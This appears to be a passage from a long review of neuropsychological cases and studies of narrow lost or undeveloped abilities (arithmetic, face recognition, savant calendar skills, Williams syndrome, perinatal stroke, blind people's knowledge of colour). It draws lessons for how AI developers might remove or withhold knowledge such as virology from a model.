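Cappelletti and colleagues followed IH's arithmetic for about three years. They distinguish three kinds of knowledge:

- Facts are answers learned by heart, such as 7 × 8 = 56.
- Procedures are the steps taught at school, such as starting with the right-hand column and carrying.
- Concepts are an understanding of what the operations do, for example that 7 × 8 must equal 7 × 5 plus 7 × 3.

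Someone who understands multiplication but has forgotten that 7 × 8 is 56 can work it out by adding 7 × 5 and 7 × 3. The patient IH's knowledge of arithmetic facts and procedures deteriorated, while his understanding of the concepts held up. Over roughly two years, his accuracy in written multiplication fell from 69% to 48%, while his accuracy in written addition never fell below 96%. He often multiplied using long, inefficient methods of his own, which gave him more chances to make mistakes. But inventing a workable method requires some understanding of multiplication, even if the person cannot put it into words.

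IH's ability with numbers was spared only temporarily. In August 2000 he could still count a set of dots, but he could no longer attempt to say which of two numbers was larger. A researcher who first met him then would have had no reason to think of number as a separate ability.

Other patients have lost different parts of arithmetic. After a stroke, a man called DRC had trouble recalling number facts and did poorly on whole-number sums, but according to Dowker, he did about as well as healthy people on fractions, decimals and numerical reasoning. Mr N could not reliably add 2 and 2, but he could compare two-digit numbers, place numbers roughly where they belonged on a line and reject wildly wrong answers. Another patient could not make such approximations but could still give some exact answers learned by rote. Researchers have also described patients who remember arithmetic facts but no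 longer understand the operations behind them.

The losses can be even narrower. Dowker cites three patients, one who had specific trouble with addition, one with subtraction and one with multiplication. Another patient could subtract large numbers when no borrowing was needed, but had considerable difficulty with smaller numbers that required it. *The residual calculation abilities of a patient with severe aphasia* describes a woman who avoided borrowing by always taking the smaller digit from the larger, a mistake that children often make. For 52 − 37, this method gives 25 instead of 15.

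A gap this small can exist without brain damage. Dowker tested a university student who had an A grade in A-level mathematics, the English school-leaving qualification. The student did outstandingly well on every part of a set of arithmetic tests except subtraction with borrowing, on which she scored zero. If she later had a stroke, a neuropsychologist who did not know her history might conclude that it had destroyed a component for borrowing. Researchers seldom have test results from before an injury, so the narrowest losses are the easiest to misinterpret.

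Some psychologists think arithmetic develops from subitizing, the ability to see at a glance that there are two or three objects without counting them. Gosling, Demeyere and Dowker (2023), in *Numerical Cognition after Brain Injury*, cite a study in which infants who showed no sign of subitizing were much slower to read three-digit numbers as schoolchildren. But in their own study of nine adults with brain damage, the two whose subitizing was clearly impaired differed greatly in how well they could still add. Subitizing may help a child learn to add but be unnecessary for an adult who already can, much as S.A. could still use what he had learned through language.

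### How often calculation fails alone

Individual cases show that a narrow loss is possible but not how common it is. Duricy and colleagues collected 27 published cases of damage to the left parietal lobe, towards the upper back of the brain, and sorted the number tests into four groups.

| Ability | Example of a test | Patients impaired |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | Judging which of two sets has more dots | 4 of 25 tested |
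| Calculation | Working out an exact sum | 22 of 27 tested |
| Counting and order | Putting numbers in sequence | 8 of 19 tested |
| Transcoding | Writing "forty" as 40 | 11 of 22 tested |

Only 15 of the patients had taken tests of all four abilities. A count from the published table shows that six of the 15 were impaired in calculation alone, and five of those six did not have aphasia.

These six look like the purest cases, but Duricy and colleagues would probably disagree. They think a sense of approximate quantity is central to number, so they classify failed calculation with intact approximation as secondary acalculia, caused by something like poor memory or attention. For them, the clearest cases of primary acalculia are the four patients who failed at both calculation and approximation. This classification depends on their theory of number. A person who has forgotten the multiplication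 tables has lost something numerical, even if their sense of quantity is intact.

All four patients with impaired approximation had damage to the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe. Four other patients with damage there could still calculate, and the three who took approximation tests passed them. Exact calculation may therefore depend on approximation and not the other way round, but four cases are too few to be confident.

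The review also cannot show how often a stroke impairs calculation alone. Duricy and colleagues suspect that researchers mostly find such patients because they fail a short arithmetic test, often in a clinic for aphasia. Researchers might therefore miss someone who had lost only the ability to approximate. Ardila and Rosselli cite a group of 98 patients with left-sided damage that is probably a better guide to frequency. Only six of those patients had acalculia without aphasia.

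Calculation is also easy to disturb. Dowker describes a study of 36 patients with brain disease or localised damage, all of whom could still process quantities. Most of those with localised damage had trouble calculating, whether or not the damage affected the parietal lobes. Because calculation depends on so many other abilities, it will often fail, and most of those failures will not be specific to calculation.

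### Faces without objects, and objects without faces

Face recognition has parts too. *Progress in perceptual research* (Albonico and Barton, 2019) describes two main forms of acquired prosopagnosia. In one, people no longer perceive the structure of a face properly. In the other, they perceive faces better but cannot connect what they see with their memories of people. The first tends to follow damage further back in the brain, and the second damage nearer the front of the temporal lobe, which lies behind the temple. The damage is usually on the right side or on both sides.

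Albonico and Barton report that some people with acquired prosopagnosia can still recognise objects normally, as WJ could with his sheep, but others cannot. Reading is a particularly useful comparison because most adults have practised it for years. People with damage only on the right side of the brain usually read normally, but they often have trouble recognising a typeface or whose handwriting they are reading. Their loss may therefore extend beyond faces to other ways of identifying people.

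CK, a man with a head injury, had the opposite problem. In 1997 Morris Moscovitch and colleagues published 19 experiments with him. He could not recognise objects normally by sight and had great difficulty reading, but his recognition of faces was normal as long as they were upright. He was much worse than other people at recognising upside-down faces.

The opposite pattern can also be developmental. *Evidence for normal novel object recognition abilities in developmental prosopagnosia* (Fry, Wilmer and colleagues, 2020) discusses AW, the only reported person with a selective developmental problem in recognising objects. She had severe difficulty remembering doors, cars, guns and tools, but none with houses or sunglasses. This division would be hard to predict from everyday categories.

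### Whether faces are only harder

Nearly all faces have two eyes above a nose and a mouth, so telling two people apart depends on small differences. Recognising a chair as a chair is much less demanding. Face blindness might therefore be a resource artefact, in which a slight weakness in vision as a whole causes trouble with faces long before anyone notices it with objects. That would make it difficult to explain CK, who could recognise faces but had trouble recognising objects.

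Another explanation is that faces are special only because people have so much practice with them. Albonico and Barton cite an estimate that a typical person can recognise about 5,000 faces, and few people have comparable experience with anything else. Damage might affect a system that people use to tell apart members of any category they know very well. This explanation is consistent with the case of CK, who might have lost ordinary object recognition but kept the system for expert recognition.

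Research on cars gives the practice account some support. Albonico and Barton report that people with either form of prosopagnosia tend to recognise cars less well than their knowledge of cars would predict. In a study that Fry and colleagues cite, accuracy rose with knowledge of cars about half as steeply in people with developmental prosopagnosia as in healthy people.

The cases of WJ and a man called Edward are harder to reconcile with the idea that prosopagnosia reflects a general difficulty in telling similar things apart. WJ learned to tell his sheep apart after his strokes. Edward, who had severe developmental prosopagnosia, trained to become an expert at recognizing invented objects called Greebles. Both men may have used different methods from other people, however.

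### The dispute over developmental prosopagnosia

The share of people with developmental prosopagnosia who also have trouble recognizing objects depends heavily on how researchers count. Geskin and Behrmann reviewed 238 published cases with measures of both accuracy and speed, and found that 80% had trouble with objects. They counted anyone who scored more than 1.7 standard deviations below average on either measure. Fry and colleagues report that 22% of 459 cases had trouble when only accuracy counts and the cut-off is 2 standard deviations, compared with an expected 2.5% of healthy people.

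Either way of counting can be defended. Counting slow responses catches people who compensate, for example by comparing two cars one detail at a time, but including more measures gives everyone more chances to fail. If the two scores were unrelated, about 9% of healthy people would fall below the looser cut-off on at least one. That is far less than 80%, so chance failures do not explain the association, but they do make the exact percentage hard to interpret.

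In *On the Relation between Face and Object Recognition in Developmental Prosopagnosia*, Gerlach, Klargaard and Starrfelt (2016) set out to make the object tests harder. They tested 10 people with developmental prosopagnosia and 20 without it. In one task, participants had to say whether a drawing showed a real object or an invented one, such as an animal that was half wolf and half donkey. They had to take in the whole shape, because a single familiar part was not enough to tell them the answer.

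The ten did about as well as the comparison group with ordinary line drawings, but worse with silhouettes. They also did worse on a memory test for cars, with a median score of 42 out of 72 compared with 51. The people who were worst at remembering faces also tended to be worst at recognising silhouettes. The correlation was 0.87, based on only eight people, but it is what one would expect if a single problem affected both abilities.

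Two of the ten, PP07 and PP27, scored normally on every object test. Gerlach and colleagues counted neither as having a dissociation, because they also required the gap between a person's face and object scores to be unusual. The decision was close for PP07, who scored 2.29 standard deviations below average on the face test and 0.56 above average on the car test, a gap of 2.85.

Scores on the two tests correlated at only 0.08 in the comparison group, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.08), or about 1.36. PP07's gap is therefore about 2.1 standard deviations. If gaps follow a bell curve, about 2% of healthy people would have one at least this large in the same direction. The figure is 3% under Gerlach and colleagues' test, which allows for the small comparison group, and this narrowly missed their threshold. With silhouettes in place of cars, the figure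 was 14%. The study is good evidence that many people with face blindness have subtler trouble with objects, but it does not show that all of them do.

Fry and colleagues examined the role of practice. They used Ziggerins, computer-generated objects that nobody had seen before, in a memory test modelled on the standard face memory test. Both tests have a maximum score of 72.

| Test | 30 people with developmental prosopagnosia | 30 people without it |
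|---|---|---|
| Remembering faces | 38.3 | 59.8 |
| Remembering Ziggerins | 58.2 | 57.0 |

The two groups were also about equally fast with the Ziggerins. Only one of the 30 people with prosopagnosia was impaired on them, compared with three in the other group. Twenty-two of the 30 met strict criteria for a classical dissociation.

Fry and colleagues conclude that people with developmental prosopagnosia can perceive and remember objects normally, but that some may benefit less from experience with familiar kinds of object. This would explain why they do worse with cars than with Ziggerins. But the study used only one kind of novel object, and it used the face test both to select participants and to measure their gaps. People selected for a low score usually do a little better when retested, so the gaps are probably somewhat exaggerated. Selection alone is unlikely to explain a difference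 of more than 20 points, especially as the participants had also done badly on a test of famous faces.

The strongest challenge to the 2016 result came from two of the researchers who had produced it. In *Evidence for a Classical Dissociation between Face and Object Recognition*, Gerlach and Starrfelt (2024) gave the same tests to 21 new people with developmental prosopagnosia and 21 without. The prosopagnosic group had no significant trouble with silhouettes or cars, and the earlier correlation between face and silhouette scores did not reappear. The difference between their face and object scores was far larger than in the comparison group.

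Gerlach and Starrfelt also tested the idea that faces are harder because they look so alike. Participants saw two faces or two houses together and judged whether they were identical. Non-identical pairs differed in one to four details, so the researchers could make the houses more alike than the faces, or the reverse. The earlier group did worse than the comparison group on whichever category was more alike, so its apparent problem with faces depended on similarity. The new group was as accurate as the comparison group in every condition.

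These people could see the difference between two similar faces side by side but could not recognise faces they had learned a few minutes earlier. They remembered cars normally under the same conditions. Their loss seems narrower than "face recognition" suggests, since it affects learning or remembering faces much more than telling them apart.

Gerlach and Starrfelt suggest that the two groups have different disorders with the same main symptom. In their view, the first group has a general problem with perceiving shape that affects faces most, while the second has a problem specific to faces. The first group may instead be more severely affected by the same disorder. It scored lower on the face-memory test, and its object scores were no worse than that difference would predict. However, the groups scored about the same on a questionnaire about everyday problems with faces.

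The dispute matters for AI systems built to lack an ability because it concerns an ability that never developed. If the interdependence view were right about faces, people who grew up unable to recognise them should usually have abnormal object recognition too. Some do, but most of Fry and colleagues' participants and Gerlach and Starrfelt's second group did not, at least on the tests they took. An ability can therefore fail to develop while closely related abilities remain within the normal range.

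### Recognising a face without knowing it

Some people with prosopagnosia react to familiar faces that they say they do not recognise, which psychologists call covert recognition. In 1984 Russell Bauer showed photographs of famous people and relatives to LF, a man with severe prosopagnosia. Bauer read out five names for each face and measured LF's skin conductance, which rises with slight increases in sweating. LF picked out the right name no more often than chance, but his skin conductance rose most for the right name about 60% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

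Edward de Haan and colleagues reported in 1987 that a man who could not recognise faces learned to pair them with the right names more easily than with wrong ones. This is indirect evidence that he had retained something about the people, because otherwise both kinds of pair should have been equally hard. Not everyone with prosopagnosia shows such effects, and they are less common in people who have severe trouble perceiving faces.

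Bauer proposed that faces reach the brain's emotional systems by a separate route, which survived in LF, so conscious recognition could be completely lost while another response to faces remained. Martha Farah and two colleagues offered a simpler explanation in 1993, using an artificial network that linked faces, facts about people and names. After they damaged its face units, the network was poor at naming but relearned correct face-name pairs faster than it learned incorrect ones. It had no second route, but its remaining connections held enough knowledge to make relearning easier, though too little to produce a name.

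Both explanations may be right for different patients, but they have different consequences for AI. If Farah's explanation also applies to a large model, developers who try to remove dangerous knowledge could leave enough behind for the model to relearn the rest with much less training than a model that had never learned it. They would need to measure how quickly the model relearns the knowledge, as well as how it answers questions.

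People with prosopagnosia can improve with training, although nobody has found a cure. Albonico and Barton describe a trial in which ten people with acquired prosopagnosia practised for 11 weeks at seeing ever finer differences between faces. Their sensitivity to facial shape rose by 21 percentage points compared with a control condition, and by 10 points for faces they had not practised on. The gains remained three months later. Albonico and Barton think it highly unlikely that an injury would destroy every part of the widespread brain network that responds to faces, so training may be able to use what remains.

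### What counts as one ability

In *Developmental Dyscalculia in Relation to Individual Differences in Mathematical Abilities*, Dowker (2024) quotes the view that "there is no such thing as arithmetical ability, only arithmetical abilities". As well as evidence from patients, she reports a study in which she gave 80 four-year-olds several tests of counting and of understanding what counting is for. Children who did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Yet 22% of those who counted proficiently did not understand that counting is a way to find out how many things there are, and 41% of those who did not count proficiently did.

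Dowker found similar gaps among 291 primary school children. Those who were good at calculation were usually also good at estimating answers and at using one sum to work out another, but some children did much better at one of these skills than at the others. Among 204 children identified by their schools as having difficulty with arithmetic, scores on the three skills were not significantly correlated. She suggests that the skills may normally become more integrated as a child learns. Weakness in one could prevent this, or a failure to integrate them could hold back each one. Arithmetic may therefore be less unified in people who are bad at it than in people who are good at it. If so, findings from patients and struggling learners may not apply to a highly capable system.

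Dowker does not write about AI, but her findings suggest a problem for developers who want to remove a whole field of knowledge from a model. "Virology", like "mathematics", is the name of a school or university subject, and a model may not store it as one thing. It includes facts about particular viruses, laboratory procedures and general principles of biology. If developers removed only the facts, the model might still be able to work many of them out from the principles, as a person can work out 7 × 8 by adding 7 × 5 and 7 × 3.

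The same divisions could also help developers. If a dangerous task depends on one procedure, they might be able to remove it and leave most of the model's knowledge of biology intact, just as a patient can lose borrowing and still subtract. They would then have to check that the model could not reach the same result by another method. IH could still multiply after the methods he had learned at school began to fail, but he was slower and made more mistakes. A model could make up for such mistakes by trying a roundabout method thousands of times and keeping the attempt that worked.

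## Abilities that never develop, and savant skills

IH and PS lost abilities they once had. An AI system whose developers never taught it virology would have more in common with people in whom an ability never formed, because everything else those people can do developed without it. In developmental prosopagnosia, the ability to recognise faces never forms properly, but that ability is a small part of what a person learns. Savants and people with Williams syndrome have much wider gaps.

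### Working out the weekday of a date

Some savants can name the weekday of a date decades away within seconds, a skill psychologists call calendar calculation. The calendar is so regular that a few rules are enough to do this, though it looks like an impossible feat of memory. For example, someone who knows that 1 March 2015 was a Sunday can work out the weekday of 15 September 2015, which came 198 days later. That is 28 weeks and 2 days, so it was a Tuesday.

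1. March, April and May have 92 days between them, which is 13 weeks and one day. 1 June therefore fell one weekday later than 1 March, on a Monday.
2. June, July and August also have 92 days, so 1 September was a Tuesday.
3. The 1st, 8th, 15th, 22nd and 29th of a month always share a weekday, so 15 September was a Tuesday too.

Other years take a little more work because an ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day. A date moves on by one weekday each year, or by two if a 29 February comes in between. Over 28 years these shifts normally add up to 35 days, or five weeks, so the calendar repeats. 15 September 1987 was therefore also a Tuesday. Years such as 1900, which have no leap day, break the 28-year cycle, but the whole calendar repeats every 400 years.

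Hughes, Ward and colleagues (2018), in *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, taught volunteers rules like the three above in an online session of about 35 minutes. Afterwards, people with neither autism nor a savant skill named the right weekday about three times in four, compared with one time in seven by guessing. The training covered only dates in 2015, and they took more than ten seconds over each date. Savants are much faster, cover many more years and have usually taught themselves.

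Most calendar savants cannot explain how they identify the weekday of a date, but some of their behaviour suggests they use rules. March and November always begin on the same weekday, and Hughes and colleagues cite evidence that savants answer a question about 1 November more quickly just after one about 1 March. That would be odd if they looked up each date separately in memory. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language* (Mottron, Ostrolenk and Gagnon, 2021) argues that savants absorb the rules from a small number of calendars without putting them into words. A savant can list the years in which March began on a Friday as quickly as they can name the weekday of 31 July 1914.

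Savants' methods can be very personal. *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* describes FC, who is autistic and named the correct weekday for 18 of 20 dates. He said he thinks of the days as musical notes, with C for Monday, D for Tuesday and so on up to B for Sunday.

Memory also plays a part. Minati and Sigala (2013), in *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator*, studied YV, a man with postgraduate training in mathematics who is not autistic and can name the correct weekday for up to 93 dates in a minute. His method takes about four additions and three divisions per date. When judging whether a date was a Monday, he was right 97% of the time for dates close to the present, which he had practised, and 77% of the time for dates before 1801 or after 2199. Scans linked the practised dates mainly to visual and memory regions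 and the remote ones to regions at the front of the brain. Minati and Sigala think that practice gradually replaces calculation with recall. YV's case shows that this skill can exist without a savant's difficulties, but it doesn't show what happens in a savant's brain.

### Are savant skills independent of general ability?

Courchesne, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *Interests and Strengths in Autism, Useful but Misunderstood*, describe C.A., an autistic boy of 13 who had absolute pitch and could work out the weekday of a given date, a skill his parents had only recently noticed. He scored at the second percentile for verbal comprehension and did even worse at understanding language. But his calendar skill was modest, and he reached the 27th percentile on one measure of non-verbal reasoning. He may have been using the strongest part of his general ability to work out dates, which would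 make the skill less isolated than his overall IQ suggests.

A man called Christopher is harder to explain in this way, because his outstanding ability is language. The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli reported in 1995 that he could not look after himself but had some command of more than 15 languages. Dąbrowska (2015), in *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?*, notes that researchers cite him as evidence that language depends at least partly on a specialised module. She objects that a separation between abilities in an adult may itself be a product of development, so it does not show that anyone is born with such a module. She is right, but Christopher still shows that someone can learn languages extremely well while having great difficulty with much else. His case does not show how often that could happen, since researchers studied him because he was so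 unusual.

Autism is much more common than savant skills of this kind, so Hughes and colleagues asked what distinguishes autistic people who have an outstanding talent. They gave questionnaires to 44 autistic people with such a skill, 36 autistic people without one, and 31 people with neither autism nor a savant skill. Compared with the other autistic people, the savants reported greater sensitivity to things such as light and noise, more interest in systems and technical detail, and a stronger need to get things "just right". The two autistic groups did not differ in how much they preferred details to the whole picture. Results on a separate measure of attention to detail were inconclusive.

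Francesca Happé and Pedro Vital suggested in 2009 that autistic people who pay little attention to the social world have more time and mental capacity left for a talent. If they were right, the savants should have had weaker social and communication skills than the other autistic people, but on the questionnaires they reported about the same. This result doesn't support the hope that an AI would become a better engineer because it had learned nothing about people.

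Hughes and colleagues recruited autistic adults with enough general ability to consent for themselves, and most had a diagnosis of Asperger syndrome. Someone with C.A.'s difficulties would probably not have been included, so the results are better evidence about why some autistic people develop a talent than about how a talent can coexist with low general ability. The participants also judged for themselves whether they had a talent.

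The calendar lesson was a second experiment with some of the same people. None of the savants already had the skill it taught, and all three groups did equally well on a mental arithmetic test beforehand.

| Group | People | Correct weekdays | Average time on the harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic, with a savant skill | 13 | 74% | 17.8 seconds |
| Autistic, without one | 10 | 58% | 12.1 seconds |
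| Neither | 35 | 77% | 12.1 seconds |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but the savants were clearly slower. Hughes and colleagues think the savants were checking their answers, which fits the wish to get things just right. They conclude that savant skills come more from obsessive practice than from the special talent for spotting patterns that Mottron and colleagues favour as an explanation. But the experiment doesn't test that explanation fairly, because Mottron and colleagues think savants discover rules without instruction, and here the researchers explained the rules to everyone.

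Both explanations attribute calendar calculation to general processes, such as practice, memory and pattern-finding, that a person has applied to one subject for years. This is almost certainly right, since the modern calendar is far too recent for people to have evolved a mental system for it. Still, savant skills don't depend on high general ability. Hughes and colleagues cite a finding that savants score no higher on standard intelligence tests than other autistic people. A general learner can apparently become very good at one thing and stay poor at most others, though nobody planned it in the cases we know about.

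### Williams syndrome

Williams syndrome affects about one baby in 7,500 and is caused by the loss of a small piece of chromosome 7. People with it have an average IQ of about 60 and severe difficulty with spatial tasks, yet many speak fluently, and adolescents and adults score in the normal range on standard face-recognition tests. Ursula Bellugi and colleagues drew attention to this contrast in 1988, and some researchers later described language and face processing in Williams syndrome as "intact". Children with specific language impairment have poor language and a normal IQ, so the two conditions together seemed to show a double dissociation between language and general intelligence.

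The claim about language has not held up well. Children with Williams syndrome start talking late, and Dąbrowska reports that their language scores are usually about right for their mental age but well below normal for their actual age. She also describes a study in which children with specific language impairment did much better than children with Williams syndrome on non-verbal tests and at least as well on language tests. These results were not a double dissociation, because the children with Williams syndrome did not do better on language.

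Annette Karmiloff-Smith had a different objection, which applies even when scores are normal. The Benton test, a standard test of face recognition, asks people to match photographs of faces. Most people rely heavily on the spacing between features, but someone could also pass by comparing noses. The researcher would then mistake that person's compensation for a spared ability.

*Face processing in Williams syndrome is already atypical in infancy* (2015), by D'Souza, Cole, Karmiloff-Smith and seven colleagues, looked for such differences in 21 infants and toddlers with Williams syndrome, 11 with Down syndrome and 36 who were developing typically. All three groups had mental ages of around 14 to 16 months. Each child repeatedly saw a simple yellow cartoon face, and then saw it beside a changed version. Some changes replaced the round eyes with squares or diamonds, and others moved the features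 closer together or further apart. A child who looked longer at one of the two faces had presumably noticed the difference.

The children with Williams syndrome seemed to notice new eyes but not new spacing, while the typically developing children noticed new spacing. D'Souza and colleagues conclude that theorists can no longer use Williams syndrome as evidence for an independent face module.

That conclusion is too strong for this experiment. On the usual measure, the share of time spent looking at the new face, the groups did not differ. They differed when the researchers compared each child's longest look at either face, but only in the first four of eight trials. Even then, a direct comparison between the children with Williams syndrome and the typically developing children was significant for the eyes but not for the spacing. Studies of older people also disagree. Some found that turning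 faces upside down disrupts recognition less in people with Williams syndrome than in others, which suggests that people with the syndrome rely less on spacing. But Tager-Flusberg and colleagues tested 47 adolescents and adults with the syndrome and concluded that their face processing was normal.

### Why the rest of a developing mind may not be normal

Karmiloff-Smith's argument does not depend on the infant study. When a stroke destroys part of an adult's brain, the systems for faces, grammar and number have already formed, so it makes sense to ask which ones survived. According to neuroconstructivism, the view she developed, an infant has no such finished systems. They form gradually, and each influences how the others develop. A genetic difference present from conception affects the brain before there are separate systems for it to damage or spare. D'Souza and colleagues therefore think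 of the brain in Williams syndrome as one that has developed differently throughout, and object to describing it as a normal brain with some parts missing.

This is why Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith reject the assumption that when one ability fails to develop, the rest of the mind develops normally. In their two-route network, even the undamaged route developed differently than it would have in a normal network. A researcher who saw only the trained network might have mistaken its remaining skills for those of a normal network with one part removed.

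The argument shows that the assumption is unsafe, but not that it is always false. Many people with developmental prosopagnosia recognise objects normally, as far as anyone can tell. A defender of neuroconstructivism can reply that they may do it in an unusual way, but needs to say what test would reveal the difference.

In *Logic and felicity in the face of intellectual disability*, Achimova, Musolino and colleagues (2026) make the best recent case that some language abilities in Williams syndrome are as good as they appear. They tested 32 people with the syndrome, aged 11 to 47, and 32 adults without it on words such as "all", "some", "or" and "two". In a typical question, three white clouds appear on a screen and a voice bets that some of them will turn grey. The participant sees what happens and says whether the voice was right.

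If all three clouds turn grey, both answers are reasonable, because "some" is logically true whenever "all" is, but people often take it to mean "some but not all". In a second experiment, participants heard two descriptions of the same scene and chose the better one.

| Measure | People with Williams syndrome | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when only one answer was right | 93% | 99% |
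| Accepted "some" when "all" was true | 70% | 65% |
| Chose the better description | 96% | 99.7% |

Achimova and colleagues put most weight on the second row. One neuroconstructivist suggestion is that people with Williams syndrome use their good memory for sounds to make up for a shallow grasp of meaning. But speakers hardly ever say "some" when they could say "all", so nobody could easily learn the logical meaning of "some" by remembering how others use it. Achimova and colleagues conclude that their participants understand how the sets these words describe relate to each other, as other adults do.

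They also answer Karmiloff-Smith's objection that success on such tasks proves little because typical children master them by about age seven. They argue that a skill can develop early and still require complex computation. This is a fair point about complexity, but their comparison group consisted of adults with no intellectual disability. The study therefore shows that people with Williams syndrome have this knowledge, but not that they have more of it than their general ability would predict. Participants with Williams syndrome who had higher verbal scores also made fewer mistakes. "Not all" was the hardest expression, and six of the 32 got fewer than half of those questions right.

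Achimova and colleagues no longer defend the original claim. They cite a review of 38 studies in which people with Williams syndrome had weaker grammar than typically developing people, even those of the same mental age. They also accept that spatial, number and language skills all seem to develop along the usual path in Williams syndrome, only more slowly, which weakens the old contrast between spared and impaired modules. But they still see knowledge of logical words as a sign of modularity, because it develops despite the intellectual disability.

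In other research they describe, adolescents and adults with Williams syndrome knew about as much about different animals as a typical 10-year-old, but they understood life and death more as a preschool child does. They had no category of living things that included both animals and plants. Fluent speech would hide this gap. By analogy, an AI that developed without some central idea might still know many of the facts that usually go with it. A test of facts alone would then miss the gap and any mistakes it caused elsewhere.

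### Language after a stroke at birth

Most adults understand and produce sentences mainly with the left side of the brain. If a stroke destroys the language areas there, the right side can make up for only some of the loss. *The long-term negative impact of childhood stroke on language* reports that fewer than 24% of adults recover fully from aphasia within 18 months.

The result can be very different when the stroke happens around the time of birth, as it does in at least one in 4,000 babies. In *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke*, Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2022) studied people who had a large stroke on the left side as newborns. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Newborn Babies Who Suffered Stroke Regain Language Function*, a summary of the group's earlier findings, reports that teenagers and young adults used the right side of the brain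 for language a decade or two after such a stroke. *Functional partitioning of sentence processing and emotional prosody* adds that these participants did well on every part of language tested, including complicated sentences. Their scans showed activity in regions directly opposite the usual ones and arranged in a similar way.

Language moved to areas on the right side of the brain that mirror the usual language areas on the left, rather than to whatever tissue was free. This suggests that both sides start out with a similar potential for language, and that the right side normally uses little of it. The right side also does other work, such as recognising emotion in a speaker's voice. Newport and colleagues found that the relocated language areas were partly separate from the areas for emotion, and suggest that each function works best with its own tissue.

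Recovery from a stroke at birth has limits. Children may be slow to start talking and score below other children for years, although much of this effect is due to epilepsy, and those without epilepsy often have only subtle problems, if any. In *Right Structural and Functional Reorganization in Four-Year-Old Children*, children whose language pathways had shifted further to the right had better language, but this correlation does not show that the shift was the cause. *Against cortical reorganisation* points out that most people who have had a stroke around birth develop lifelong disabilities affecting movement, thinking or behaviour, though a child with such a disability can still learn to speak well.

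These children had lost the tissue that usually handles language, but they still heard speech, so another part of the brain could learn language from it. Similarly, if a developer disabled part of a network before training but left the data unchanged, the rest of the network might learn the ability anyway. Preventing an ability from forming would probably require changing the data as well.

### What people born blind know about appearance

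By contrast, people who are blind from birth because of a problem with their eyes have undamaged brains but have never received the usual information about how things look. They are therefore closer than J, who saw faces all her life, to an AI whose developers leave a subject out of its training data. Researchers in the 1980s found that Kelli, a blind girl of four, already knew that colour is a property of objects that only the eyes can detect. The philosopher John Locke, as Yazzolino, Aheimer and colleagues recall, had argued that people born blind have no true knowledge of colour.

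In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested 20 people blind from birth. According to AOP's *Elephant or hippo* (2019), a summary of the study, participants put animals in order of size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people differed on colour but gave similar answers about size, shape and texture. Both groups thought, for example, that dolphins are shaped like sharks.

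Even where blind and sighted people gave similar answers, the details sometimes differed. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that both groups ranked elephants above bears and cows in size, but only the sighted people thought that bears are larger than cows. In another study it cites, most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* likewise found that blind and sighted people share much of their knowledge and differ most over animals, which few people get to touch.

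Some of this knowledge must come from being told, since nobody could work out that American school buses are yellow. But Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, think that blind people also infer an object's appearance from its purpose. They asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours manufactured objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. In each pair, many colours helped one object do its job but not the other.

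Blind and sighted people both gave more colours to the objects that benefited from them, and by about the same amount. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that "colors grab a kid's attention". A sighted participant said, "The ones we own are colorful." The average blind person's answers correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted comparison group, and the average sighted person's at 0.72. The gap was wider for the differences within pairs, at 0.51 for blind people and 0.86 for sighted people.

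These results fit the idea that blind people reason from an object's purpose, but a simpler explanation is also possible. People often describe children's books as colourful in conversation, so blind participants could have learned some of the answers directly. Hauptman and colleagues accept that explicit descriptions play a part, but argue that they cannot be the whole explanation, because a remembered fact helps only with objects a person has heard about, or with similar ones.

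Hauptman and colleagues also put the questions to a version of GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, that had learned only from text. Its answers correlated at 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people, who agreed more closely with each other. Like them, it gave more colours to the objects that benefited from them. It is still unclear whether the model reasoned about purposes or drew on its huge amount of training text, but either way it had learned about appearance without seeing anything.

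Savants and people with Williams syndrome are evidence that a mind can develop very unevenly. The blind participants and the children who had strokes at birth are evidence that a learner without the usual input or brain tissue will often reach the same result another way. Much depends on whether the missing information is available elsewhere. The monkeys raised without seeing faces had no other way to learn what faces look like, whereas blind people can learn about the visible world by talking with people who see it.

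People born blind have to be told what colour a school bus is, but they can work out for themselves that a fairy tale book is probably colourful. If a model learns in a similar way, leaving a subject out of its training data will be better at preventing it from learning arbitrary facts than facts it can derive from what it still knows.

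## How much every task draws on a shared capacity

A person has to reason from what a fairy tale book is for to work out that it is probably colourful, and presumably reasons the same way in chemistry lessons and in arguments about money. If nearly every task draws on a shared capacity of this kind, abilities are less separate than they appear in patients such as PS and IH.

The usual evidence for a shared capacity is that people's scores on different tests correlate. Charles Spearman reported this in 1904 and explained it by a single underlying quantity, *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one statistical factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores. Researchers who built their test batteries independently also found almost the same factor, with correlations above 0.95.

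### Why test scores correlate

A correlation between two abilities across people describes how people differ from one another, but it is a poor guide to whether one person could lose one ability and keep the other. People with a strong right hand usually have a strong left hand too, because diet, exercise and genes affect both, but nobody expects a broken right wrist to weaken the left. Good schooling could likewise raise scores in both vocabulary and arithmetic even if the two shared no brain tissue. Hanson made a genetic version of this point in the 2011 debate when he suggested that people who are clever in different ways have children together.

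Krakauer therefore separates *g* as a statistical regularity, which hardly anyone disputes, from *g* as a real capacity that causes the regularity. Spearman believed in such a capacity and called it mental energy. Others have identified it with mental processing speed or a particular brain network.

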